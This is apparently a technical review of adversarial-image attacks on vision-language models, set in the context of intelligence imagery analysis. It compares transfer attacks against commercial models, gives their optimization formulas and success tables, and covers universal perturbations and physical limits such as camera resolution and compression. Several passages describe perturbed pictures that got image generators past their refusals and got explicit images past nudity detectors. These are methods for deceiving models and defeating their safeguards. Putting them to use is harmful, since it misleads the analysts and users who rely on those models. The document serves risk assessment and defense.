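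Here $f_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ surrogate encoders, $D_m$ measures the distance between its embeddings of the two pictures, and $\omega_m$ is its weight. The gradient of this sum is the weighted sum of the encoders' gradients. At each pixel, gradients with the same sign add up and gradients with opposite signs partly cancel, so the attack favors changes that affect all the surrogates. Those changes are more likely to affect an unseen encoder too.

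An attack can transfer much better when it uses several encoders instead of one. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran their attack with one CLIP encoder and with three. With three, the targeted success rate rose from 6 to 44.5 percent on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 23 to 76.8 percent on Claude Opus 4.6.

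Attacks transfer better when the surrogate models are more varied, as well as when there are more of them. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added two encoders trained in other ways to M-Attack, an earlier method that normally uses three CLIP encoders. Success rose by between 7.5 and 23 percentage points on six open VLMs. The largest gain was on InternVL3-78B, a larger model from the same family as one of the added surrogates. But the smallest was on InternVL3.5-14B, from the next generation of that family, so similarity to a surrogate alone does not explain the pattern.

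An attack also transfers less well when its perturbation fits the surrogate models too closely. Schlarmann and Hein's attack, which used OpenFlamingo's exact weights, kept improving up to 5,000 iterations. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the attack on commercial models improved from 69.5 to 85.5 percent between 100 and 300 iterations, then stopped improving. Further iterations presumably fit the perturbation to details that only the surrogates have.

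Researchers have tried several ways to make attacks work on more models. Yuan and colleagues filter fine-grained detail out of the gradient because they think much of it is specific to the surrogate. This raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 39 to 44.5 percent but slightly lowered it on Gemini 3 Flash. Jia and colleagues average the gradient over copies of the picture with different brightness and color, and match parts of the picture as well as the whole. Their attack, IAU-FOA, had a success rate of 85.5 percent in a trial with 100 pairs of pictures. The rate was 67.5 percent without the altered copies and 69.2 percent without the matching of parts.

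### Results on commercial models

The full IAU-FOA test, published in October 2026, is among the strongest evidence that surrogates are enough. Jia and colleagues paired each of 1,000 photographs with a random target photograph and altered the original by at most 16 steps out of 255. They used five open surrogates: three CLIP encoders, a small open VLM, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. They showed the altered pictures to six commercial models and, in August 2026, to five newer ones. The table gives targeted success rates for IAU-FOA and four of the seven earlier attacks they compared it with.

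| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Mean of six models | Mean of five newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | not tested |
| M-Attack | 21.9% | 53.5% | 30.9% | 34.8% | not tested |
| M-Attack-v2 | 38.3% | 72.3% | 52.5% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 39.0% | 72.4% | 67.3% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 67.2% | 82.2% | 77.6% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

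On the newer models, IAU-FOA succeeded 81.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6 percent against Claude Opus 5, and between 55.7 and 61.4 percent against three variants of GPT-5.6. Much of the drop in the mean comes from the choice of models, so the drop alone doesn't show that models are becoming more robust. Three of the five newer models are OpenAI's, compared with two of the original six, and the attack succeeded least often against OpenAI's models in both groups. If each company counts equally, the mean falls from 75.0 percent for the original models to 71.9 percent for the newer ones. The average success rate against OpenAI's models did fall, from 68.4 to 58.9 percent, while the rate against Google's rose slightly.

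The choice of attack method affects the success rate even more than the choice of target model. An evaluator would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was practically immune after trying only Chain of Attack, but would have put the risk at about one in five after trying only M-Attack. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe unless the evaluator used a strong attack, and the strongest attack keeps changing.

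Part of IAU-FOA's lead over the older methods probably comes from its surrogates, though. Jia and colleagues write that all but one of the rival attacks used the same five surrogates. But they report 44 percent for M-Attack on InternVL3-78B, which is close to the 43.1 percent that Wang and colleagues got with the original three surrogates and far from the 66.1 percent they got with five. MPCAttack uses all five by default, so it is the fairest comparison. IAU-FOA beats it by 16 percentage points on the six models and by 21.5 on the newer five.

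PRAF-Attack, from Wang and colleagues, gives similar results with the same five surrogates and budget. It matches the encoders' intermediate layers as well as their final output, and starts with a coarse version of the target picture before adding detail. It succeeded 92.5 percent of the time against the older GPT-4o, 60.8 percent against GPT-5.4, 70.2 percent against Gemini 3.1 and 76.5 percent against Claude 4.7. IAU-FOA did somewhat better on GPT-5.4, but PRAF-Attack did better on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 86 percent to IAU-FOA's 82.1. Claude 4.7 was easier to mislead than Claude 4.6, so newer versions are not necessarily safer.

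The studies agree well where they overlap. M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 21.9, 23.0 and 23.4 percent of the time in the tests by Jia, Wang and Yuan, respectively. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because all three tests used similar pictures and the same scoring method, and Jia also co-wrote the PRAF-Attack paper. Results for another method, AdvDiffVLM, diverged when the tests applied different rules. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 28 percent of the time in Jia and colleagues' test, which exempted it from the perturbation budget, and 1 percent of the time in Yuan and colleagues' smaller test, which held it to that budget.

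Yuan and colleagues also found wide differences among open models. Their attack succeeded 87.1 percent of the time against GLM-4.6V and 28 percent against Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma figure may be too high. Four weak attacks that succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on the other open models succeeded between 9 and 16 percent of the time on Gemma, which suggests that some of its descriptions match the target by accident.

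Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference. The attack succeeded 44.5 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 46.1 percent with it, and the changes for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also under three percentage points. This makes sense if the attack works by corrupting the embedding, because the language model then reasons from corrupted input.

### What counts as a success

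In all three studies, the commercial model describes the altered picture and the target picture in one sentence each, of at most 20 or 25 words. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of about 0.5 or more counts as a success.

This scoring method has one advantage over the true-or-false judge in the Thales study. Because the researchers scored every attack the same way, the failed attacks serve as a control. Chain of Attack succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts, so GPT-4o very rarely finds a match when an attack has had no effect. The high rates for IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack on most models must therefore reflect a real change in the models' output.

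How complete that change is depends on the cutoff. The judge's instructions describe ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with different perspectives or missing details, and ratings from 0.7 to 0.8 as the same core meaning. Wang and colleagues report PRAF-Attack's success rate at five cutoffs:

| Similarity required | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
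| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

The 0.9 cutoff is probably too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might score lower. A cutoff of 0.7 seems closest to what an opponent would want, and it roughly halves the success rate on GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues do not report results at stricter cutoffs for IAU-FOA, but its average similarity on the six commercial models was 0.60, so many of its successes can't be close matches either.

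The judge also has instructions not to penalize extra information that does not contradict the other description. A description that mentions both a bus and the fighter jet behind it could pass as a successful imitation of a picture of a bus, even though the attack would have failed for an opponent who wanted to hide the jet. Some attacks that failed to insert the bus may still have removed the jet from the description, but the studies do not count those. They measure how often attackers can insert a subject, which is only indirect evidence about hiding one.

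The fixed prompt probably favors the attacker, because asking for one short sentence encourages the model to name only the main subject. An analyst might instead ask how many aircraft are on the apron and then ask follow-up questions. An attack on the encoder should still work when the question changes, but none of the three studies tested this on commercial models.

The pictures are also only 224 by 224 pixels, so the surrogates and the target can take in the whole picture at once, and the attacker controls every pixel that the model receives. Even under these conditions, success fell when Jia and colleagues compressed or filtered the pictures first. The pictures show everyday subjects, so the success rates may not hold for overhead imagery.

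Like the Thales study, all three paired their pictures at random, so they did not measure the smaller changes that an opponent would more often want. In Jia and colleagues' data, the successful pairs were slightly more alike to begin with than the failed ones on all 12 models tested. On commercial models, the average CLIP similarity was about 0.475 for successes and 0.466 for failures. This fits the idea that small changes are easier, but the difference is tiny, and randomly paired photographs are rarely as alike as a military truck and a civilian one.

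### What the exact weights would add

The best direct measurements come from open models. Schaeffer and colleagues built four VLMs from identical starting parts and trained three of them on additional data. They made a jailbreak image using the first model and had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and useful the answers were. The rating rose from about 15 to about 87.5 percent on the attacked model, but only to between 40 and 60 percent on the other three.

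Further training weakened the image even when the data stayed the same. After three passes through the training data, a VLM scored about 40 percent on an image made when it had completed one pass, compared with about 30 percent without an attack. A closely related model trained in two stages instead of one was unaffected. But an image made using eight models closely related to the target brought the rating on most targets close to the maximum.

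If an agency trains an open model further on its own imagery, an opponent with the public version would lose some of the advantage of having the exact weights, though perhaps not all of it. If the agency trains only the language model, the protection could be much smaller against an attack that targets only the encoder, because the opponent would still have the encoder's exact weights.

The evidence is less direct for attacks that make a VLM describe the wrong picture. Some attacks built on surrogate models have outperformed white-box attacks, which use the target's own weights. Zini and colleagues at Thales had the encoder weights of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and reached 20.9 percent targeted success with a perturbation budget of 0.10. IAU-FOA reached 82.1 percent on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B without its weights and with a smaller budget of 0.063. The models and judges differ, but the gap is so wide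 that the Thales attack was almost certainly weak.

The clearest advantage of having a model's exact weights is control over the wording of its output. With LLaVA-1.5's weights and a budget of 4/255, attackers could make it output a chosen sentence word for word almost every time. PRAF-Attack targeted the related LLaVA-1.6-13B without its weights, using four times the budget. It got the general subject across 88.6 percent of the time, but produced a nearly identical description only 39.5 percent of the time. A stolen copy of the model would help an opponent much more if the report has to read "the apron is empty" than if it only has to mention a bus, which surrogates can probably achieve.

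An attacker who has the target's exact weights can also test each image privately and discard the failures. An attacker who has only surrogate models, and cannot query the target or a close equivalent, has to send the image without knowing whether it works. In Jia and colleagues' test, one in three images failed against the five newest commercial models.

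## Images and recordings supplied as files

An opponent who posts a photograph online has nearly as much control over its pixels as the attackers had in the tests on commercial models, and far more than an opponent who paints a pattern on a roof.

Besides gathering social media posts, intelligence services copy the contents of captured phones and laptops, obtain leaked documents, and buy or exchange imagery. The opponent has more control over some of these files than others. A picture on a captured phone should reach the analyst exactly as the opponent saved it, while social media platforms usually recompress the pictures posted to them. Commercial satellite imagery is harder to exploit, because the opponent would have to be the supplier or tamper with the supplier's data. Pictures from a partner service may be riskier than they seem, since the partner could have collected them from the opponent's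 own accounts.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested two attacks, each both digitally and physically. Digitally inserted patches cut the detection rates of three vehicle detectors to nearly zero, but printed patches stopped working once the drone filming them rose above about 100 feet. In the second attack, an altered recording made software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". Such recordings worked as files but failed after being played into a microphone and sent by radio.

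### When digital delivery requires a break-in

RAND's reassuring conclusion about hidden objects does not cover digital delivery, in which the opponent alters the data at the sensor or on its way to the algorithm. In RAND's scenario, the defender searches for a valuable object with its own cameras, radar and signals receivers, so the opponent would need a cyberattack to alter the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this is "a large attack surface" but do not assess it.

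For a government's own sensors, this seems right. The data travels over links and networks that the government controls, so an opponent has to break into one of them to change a pixel. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that an attacker who already has that access will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI system more practical than an optimized input. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

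The assumption fails for open-source collection, because the defender's own staff or software bring the file inside. Security software has no obvious reason to block the file, since it is a valid picture with no malicious code. Two of the physical obstacles in RAND's study also disappear, because whoever makes a photograph chooses its angle and scale, which an attacker on the ground cannot do when a drone films a vehicle. RAND's main safeguard, comparing data from several kinds of sensor, is also less useful, because a picture from a stranger's phone has no matching radar image unless the service happened to cover the same place at the same time.

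### Misleading models that people trust

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that VLMs have given people a reason to care about adversarial images. Critics had questioned their importance because the best-known examples were curiosities, such as a panda that a classifier labeled a gibbon. People now ask chatbots whether a news photograph is genuine or a medicine is safe, and assume that the model is responding to the picture they see. If an attacker perturbs the image so that the model responds as if it were a different picture, users who trust the model may believe the attacker's falsehood. Training the model to be truthful or to refuse harmful requests does not help, because its answer is honest but based on the wrong picture.

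To find the limits of this, the four ETH Zurich researchers imagine an attacker who can show the user one picture and the model another. Even this attacker can't obtain every answer. No picture would make an honest model with internet access reply "Elon Musk" to the question "who died today?" But the attacker could get that answer by showing users a headline about a billionaire's death, giving the model a photograph of Musk, and asking "who is it?" In the airfield example, an attacker could in principle obtain "the apron is empty" because it is an honest description of some photograph. The attacker couldn't obtain a false claim about what the crews intend unless some picture would justify it.

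A real attack only approximates this ideal. The researchers used projected gradient descent, a technique about ten years old, against several public CLIP encoders. Their budget was usually 8/255, half that used in the IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack tests. They ran seven case studies and reported rates for most of the models in two of them.

In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to move each picture's embedding toward that of the words "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic. In the other experiment, they altered photographs of ten celebrities so that each would pass for each of the other nine, producing 90 pictures.

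| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for events, 3.1 Pro for people) | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
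| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

The results for real events are hard to interpret. Success was supposed to mean that the model called the event fake, but a model might have correctly called the picture fake because of its visible noise. Several of the models could identify an altered picture that way in a separate test. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers and may not always have distinguished between calling the event fake and calling the picture fake. The results table omits rates for the original photographs and for copies with random noise, which would have helped to settle this.

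The celebrity results are stronger evidence, since random noise would rarely make a model name one particular wrong person. They also suggest that the attack is easier when the chosen person is more like the one pictured. Averaged over the four models, it succeeded 52 percent of the time from man to man and 48 percent from woman to woman, but 40 percent from woman to man and 23 percent from man to woman. With only six men and four women, differences in pose or lighting could explain part of this. The attack almost never produced the chosen name at a budget of 4/255, but did so between 56 and 78 percent of the time at 16/255, depending on the model.

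The other case studies cover a wide range of harms:

- With a budget of 32/255, five of the six models said in every trial that an acne drug known to cause birth defects was safe in pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug and gave a warning.
- Every model tested switched its recommendation from a $440 watch to a $50 one after the researchers moved the cheaper watch's picture toward a Rolex.
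- Three image generators had refused to redraw ten explicit photographs as cartoons. They accepted between 70 and 100 percent of these requests once the photographs had embeddings close to those of toys.
- Grok's image generator accepted 81 percent of requests to remove clothing from altered pictures of women, having refused them all for the originals. Google's accepted 86 percent of requests for new images of public figures, which it had also refused.

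Two further findings matter more for intelligence work. Two commercial nudity detectors had flagged the explicit photographs with at least 98 percent average confidence, but flagged none of the 100 altered versions. An agency that uses similar filters to sort the contents of captured phones could miss altered pictures too. The researchers also found that Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. Analysts often use such searches to check where a picture came from, and in this case they would get the same wrong identification that the model gave.

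### What can still go wrong for the attacker

Recompression, resizing and cropping can weaken a perturbation, though often only partly. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues report that a screenshot of any of their altered pictures misled reverse image search. They give no success rate for screenshots shown to VLMs.

Text in the image is a bigger obstacle for an attacker, which matters for leaked documents. In one test, researchers tried to make models name Musk as the subject of a news article about a drug arrest. Altering only the article's photograph failed on every model. When they altered the whole screenshot, Grok and Qwen named Musk five times out of five. With a second article, whose headline named the real subject, five of the six models named Musk every time. But the attack failed when the researchers asked what the article said about the person, because the model then read the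 headline.

Liu and Lao found a seemingly opposite pattern. In their experiment, the few answers containing the attacker's chosen content came mostly from screenshots and pictures of documents. But the aims were different. Replacing a document's subject means overriding words the model can read, while inserting a web address or account number only adds to text the model is already transcribing.

The attacker usually doesn't know the analyst's question either, or how long an answer it will ask for. Long answers can expose the attack. When the ETH Zurich researchers made Grok mistake a box of Tylenol for the acne drug, its explanation mentioned that drug by name, which would puzzle anyone looking at the box. Asking for a one-sentence answer removed this clue.

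Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues call their success rates strict lower bounds, because an attacker can test many versions on a private account and post only one that works. This argument is fair for public chatbots but weaker for a classified system, which may use different prompts and image processing from the commercial version.

Finally, the attack works only if somebody collects the file. A service may choose posts by account, place or keyword, and it collects only a small share of what is online. An opponent also can't predict which phone will be captured. The opponent could alter many files to raise the chance that one is collected, but optimizing each one separately takes time.

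### One perturbation for many pictures

A universal perturbation avoids that cost. The attacker computes it once and adds it to any picture. In the targeted version, the attacker looks for a single $\delta$ that moves $n$ different pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ toward the same target in all $M$ surrogate encoders:

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x_j+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

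Making one $\delta$ that works on many pictures is harder than attacking one picture, because $\delta$ can't take advantage of a shadow or outline that only one picture contains. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested such perturbations on commercial models in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. One of the researchers works at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defense research organization. The team chose 100 target pictures, used 20 ordinary photographs to make a perturbation for each target with a budget of 16/255, and tried it on 30 other photographs. For comparison, they took perturbations that M-Attack had made for individual pictures and applied them to new ones.

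| Model | Universal: pictures used to make it | Universal: new pictures | M-Attack: pictures used to make it | M-Attack: new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 61.7% | 91.2% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75.5% | 56.7% | 80.3% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.9% | 14.5% | 2.6% |

A perturbation made from more photographs succeeds more often on new pictures. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 9 percent with two photographs, 27 percent with five and 42.3 percent with ten, and it was still rising at 20. A larger and more varied set forces the optimization to find changes that work regardless of the picture underneath.

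Lu and colleagues also reduced the work needed to add new targets. They first trained a general starting perturbation on many targets, then adapted it to each one. After 50 rounds of adaptation, it succeeded 54.7 percent of the time on new pictures with GPT-4o, slightly more often than a perturbation trained from scratch for 300 rounds.

These rates look higher than they should because an attack counted as a success if the descriptions of the altered and target pictures had a similarity above 0.3, while the tests of IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack required about 0.5. On GPT-4o the average similarity for new pictures was 0.27, so at most about 45 percent can have reached 0.5, and the true figure is probably well below that. Most keyword matches were partial, with 52 percent of descriptions containing at least one of three words associated with the target but only 9.9 percent containing all three.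 The models in the table are also old now.

All the photographs were of everyday subjects. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that its universal perturbations transferred less well between image collections than between models, so a perturbation that an opponent made with everyday photographs may work less well on pictures of military equipment.

"Universal" can also mean that one image works for many questions. Liu and Lao optimized theirs over a pool of 60 questions. Overall, 66.4 percent of answers changed, but the models differed sharply. BLIP-2 gave the same answer to the clean and altered pictures in all 2,205 comparisons, while nearly every answer from the other models changed. Liu and Lao suggest several explanations for BLIP-2's apparent immunity but don't settle on one. Such a uniform result could also mean that BLIP-2 was largely ignoring the pictures.

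If an attacker reuses a perturbation, every altered file carries the same pattern. A defender who found the pattern in one file could search for it in the rest of the collection or train a model to resist it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND similarly think that adversarial attacks in general will work only once if the defender notices.

### Whether anyone has done this

None of these studies documents an optimized image or recording in an intelligence system. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues discuss only what platforms should do if such attacks start appearing outside the laboratory. In February 2026 they reported their findings to xAI, which operates Grok, and received no reply.

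The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An object hidden from a model triggers no alert, and a slightly noisy picture looks much like one that a platform has compressed. An agency that discovered an attack would probably classify it. Companies may not share much either. CSET (2023), a research center at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where experts discussed barriers to sharing accurate information about AI vulnerabilities.

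Another, more ordinary explanation is that opponents have had little reason to attempt adversarial attacks. Agencies have only recently begun to test VLMs on imagery, and a false caption or an old photograph presented as new can mislead both people and software without the use of gradients.

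## What cameras, distance and image processing do to a perturbation

An adversarial pattern on a truck has to survive printing, weather, a lens and a sensor, and then the same compression and resizing as a photograph posted online. Someone who alters a photograph and posts it skips most of these steps. Nearly every step removes some of the pattern, usually starting with fine detail.

### From the print to the lens

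Printers and screens can't reproduce every color that an attacker's software calculates. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports significant color errors even in state-of-the-art 3D printing. Its simulations allowed for errors more than twice as large as 16 steps out of 255, a common limit on perturbations in attacks on vision-language models. Printing errors can obscure a perturbation that faint, so physical attacks usually rely on stronger, visible patterns.

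Sunlight and shadow change the brightness and color of a printed perturbation over the day. An attacker can also use light as the perturbation. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes shining shaped light onto part of a scene and reports that this misled VLMs in both simulation and physical tests.

A flat pattern looks narrower from the side, and at 60 degrees from head-on it appears half as wide. The printed pictures that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed in 2016 faced the camera almost directly, and software straightened each photograph before the classifier received it. An attacker can't arrange either condition with an opponent's drone. *AngleRoCL* (2025), which describes a way to train patches to work from many directions, still calls viewing angle a critical challenge.

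Haze adds stray light and lowers contrast. If it halves the contrast, a change of 16 steps reaches the camera as 8. In the ETH Zurich researchers' celebrity experiment, attacks that often worked with a limit of 16 steps almost never worked with a limit of 4. Over long distances, moving air also bends the light, which blurs and shifts the image.

The lens also blurs the image, because light spreads as it passes through an opening. A lens can't separate points that are closer together than about 1.22 times the wavelength times the range, divided by the lens diameter. For green light and a lens 10 centimeters wide, this is about 7 centimeters at a range of 10 kilometers. Poor focus and a moving camera make the blur worse.

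### How many pixels are left

The sensor divides the image into pixels, and the number of pixels that fall on the pattern limits what any model can receive. The width of ground that one pixel covers, called the ground sample distance, is

$$\text{ground sample distance} = \frac{\text{range} \times \text{pixel pitch}}{\text{focal length}}$$

Pixel pitch is the spacing between neighboring pixels on the sensor. For a camera 10 kilometers away with a pitch of 5 micrometers and a focal length of 0.5 meters:

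$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{m} \times 0.000005\ \text{m}}{0.5\ \text{m}} = 0.1\ \text{m}$$

A pattern 1 meter wide spans 10 pixels at 0.1 meters per pixel, but only about 3 at 0.3 meters per pixel. Details smaller than a pixel blend into an average color, and a fine, regular pattern can show up as a coarser one that isn't there, an effect called aliasing.

The linear model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this weakens the attack. In that model, changing all 150,528 inputs by 8 steps shifted the score by 4.7. A pattern of 10 by 10 pixels controls only 300 inputs. Even changing them all by the full range would shift the score by only 0.3 and lower the probability of an aircraft from 91 to 88 percent. A pattern of 3 by 3 pixels would have almost no effect. Real patches have more effect because they are placed where the model is most sensitive, but they are still limited by how few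 inputs they control.

Sensor noise disrupts a perturbation less. A pixel that collects $N$ photons typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 1 percent for a bright pixel that collects 10,000 and 10 percent for a dark one that collects 100. Noise in a dark pixel can exceed a faint perturbation, but the perturbation's effects add up across pixels while the random errors mostly cancel. Noise therefore matters most at night and when the pattern covers only a few pixels.

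### Compression, tiling and resizing

JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Video compression often discards more information. When ground software cuts the scene into tiles, a cut may run through the attacker's perturbation, and even an intact perturbation may land in a different position on the vision encoder's grid of squares than the attacker planned.

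Finally, the VLM may shrink the tile. LLaVA-1.5 would reduce a tile 1,024 pixels wide to 336, so a pattern that spanned 10 pixels would span about 3. The image, recorded at 0.1 meters per pixel, would reach the model at about 0.3 meters per pixel.

The best measurements of how processing affects attacks on current VLMs come from digital files. Jia and colleagues processed their altered images in six ways before giving them to six commercial models, using 100 image pairs per model. The table gives the mean targeted success rate for IAU-FOA and two earlier attacks.

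| Processing | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| Fewer color levels | 77.8% | 60.5% | 50.8% |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 73.7% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| Learned compression (ComDefend) | 61.8% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| Learned purification (DISCO) | 58.7% | 38.2% | 29.7% |

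Ordinary JPEG compression is weak protection, since IAU-FOA kept 94 percent of its successes. The median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value among its neighbors, was more effective, but IAU-FOA still kept 71 percent of its successes, compared with 54 or 55 percent for the other two attacks. Learned purification, which uses a neural network to try to restore the original picture, worked best against all three attacks, but more than half of IAU-FOA's attempts still succeeded.

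These rates start high because IAU-FOA did better in this small trial than in the main test with 1,000 pairs, so the relative losses are probably more reliable than the rates themselves. The losses may be larger in a real collection system, which applies several kinds of processing in a row. But they could be smaller against an attacker who expected a median filter and included it in the optimization, since the attacks tested were general-purpose. Filtering can also erase details the defender needs, such as a tail number or a thin antenna, along with the perturbation.

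### Optimizing for the losses

Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation to prepare a perturbation for conditions the attacker can't control. Instead of attacking one picture, the attacker looks for an altered picture $x'$ that works on average over random transformations $T$, such as rotation, dimming and color error:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\log p(y^{*} \mid T(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[d(T(x'), T(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

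Here $y^{*}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over the transformations, and $d$ measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation. In each round, the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, calculates the gradient for each one, and adjusts the picture using the average gradient. Averaging favors changes that help from many angles, because those that help from only one mostly cancel out.

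In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 random distortions. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 96.4 percent of the time. The rate was 83.4 percent for simulated 3D objects, for which the attacker optimizes a surface texture and software renders the object from every side. The researchers then printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier identified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It identified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

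This method can compensate for losses that vary from one view to the next, as long as the pattern remains visible. It can't restore detail that every view destroys. For one view, Athalye and colleagues describe the rendering of a texture as

$$T(x) = Mx + b$$

where the matrix $M$ determines how much each point of the texture contributes to each pixel. If a change $v$ to the texture satisfies $Mv = 0$ in every view, the model never receives it, and the gradient contains no information about it. Suppose that a print has 1,000 by 1,000 dots and the camera records it as 10 by 10 pixels. A single view then contains 100 values per color in place of a million. Optimization can choose a print that makes good use of those 100 values, but it can't get the other detail back.

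The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range of conditions, and a wider range generally requires a stronger perturbation. The simulated camera distance for the printed turtle varied by only a fifth, so the experiment provides good evidence that an attack can survive changes in angle and lighting but little evidence about distance.

### RAND's drone test

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested the effect of distance directly by driving a Jeep through a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches targeted three detectors with the same design, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. The team had full knowledge of all three detectors, kept the patches within printable colors, and made one patch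 robust to changes in scale.

Digital patches cut detection to nearly zero, but printed ones stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer record their patterns clearly. Even at 100 feet, two of the detectors still detected the Jeep with printed patches in sample frames, though they split it into two objects.

The gap between the digital and printed results reflects more than the camera's effect on the patch. The digital test used images from the datasets the team had trained the detectors on, while the field test used new footage. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert scenes, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The study illustrates the effect of altitude with sample frames but doesn't give a detection rate for each height.

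The 100-foot limit is specific to that camera and those patches. By the formula above, a lens with three times the focal length would put as many pixels on the same patch from 300 feet as the original lens did from 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker facing real surveillance distances might need patches at least the size of football fields, which would suit only large targets that rarely move. That estimate may be too high, since long-range cameras have much longer lenses than a small drone's camera. The attacker would still have to guess the opponent's camera resolution and viewing angle, and even a nearly perfect patch would fail in some frames of a video.

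### Whether the drone result applies to VLMs

RAND tested detectors in 2022, so its numbers don't carry over directly to current VLMs. The pixel limit still applies, because no model can respond to a pattern the camera didn't record. Many newer VLMs accept larger images than LLaVA-1.5, which preserves more of both the attacker's pattern and the truck.

VLMs do not seem reliably harder to mislead than detectors once the pattern is visible. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared six detectors with five small VLMs that can draw a box around a named object. They used each model's own weights to make a patch to hide its wearer. To exclude failures caused by covering part of the person, they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain gray square. The patches succeeded 18.2 to 78.3 percent of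 the time on the detectors and 9.2 to 57.7 percent on the VLMs.

When the models failed, most of the detectors usually drew no box, as did two of the VLMs. The other three VLMs, which write the coordinates as ordinary text, almost always drew a box but put it in the wrong place. An analyst might notice a missing box more easily than a misplaced one.

These results varied with the prompt's wording and with the scene. The patch for the VLM InternVL3-2B succeeded 57.7 percent of the time with the prompt used to make it, but only 28 percent with another wording. For MiniCPM-V 4.6, a different wording raised the success rate from 9.2 to 42.7 percent. On street scenes unlike the training pictures, success rose for some models and fell for others.

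Liang and colleagues added all their patches digitally, so they did not measure how a printer and camera would affect them, which is a common gap. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) acknowledges that its tests were mainly digital and did not fully account for sensor noise, lighting or camera angle.

The closest thing to RAND's comparison for VLMs comes from Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*. They used surrogate models to make patches that would cause a VLM to report a stop sign in a street scene without one. They optimized the patches over simulated views and tried them in ten real scenes on four VLMs:

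| Model | Digital patch | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
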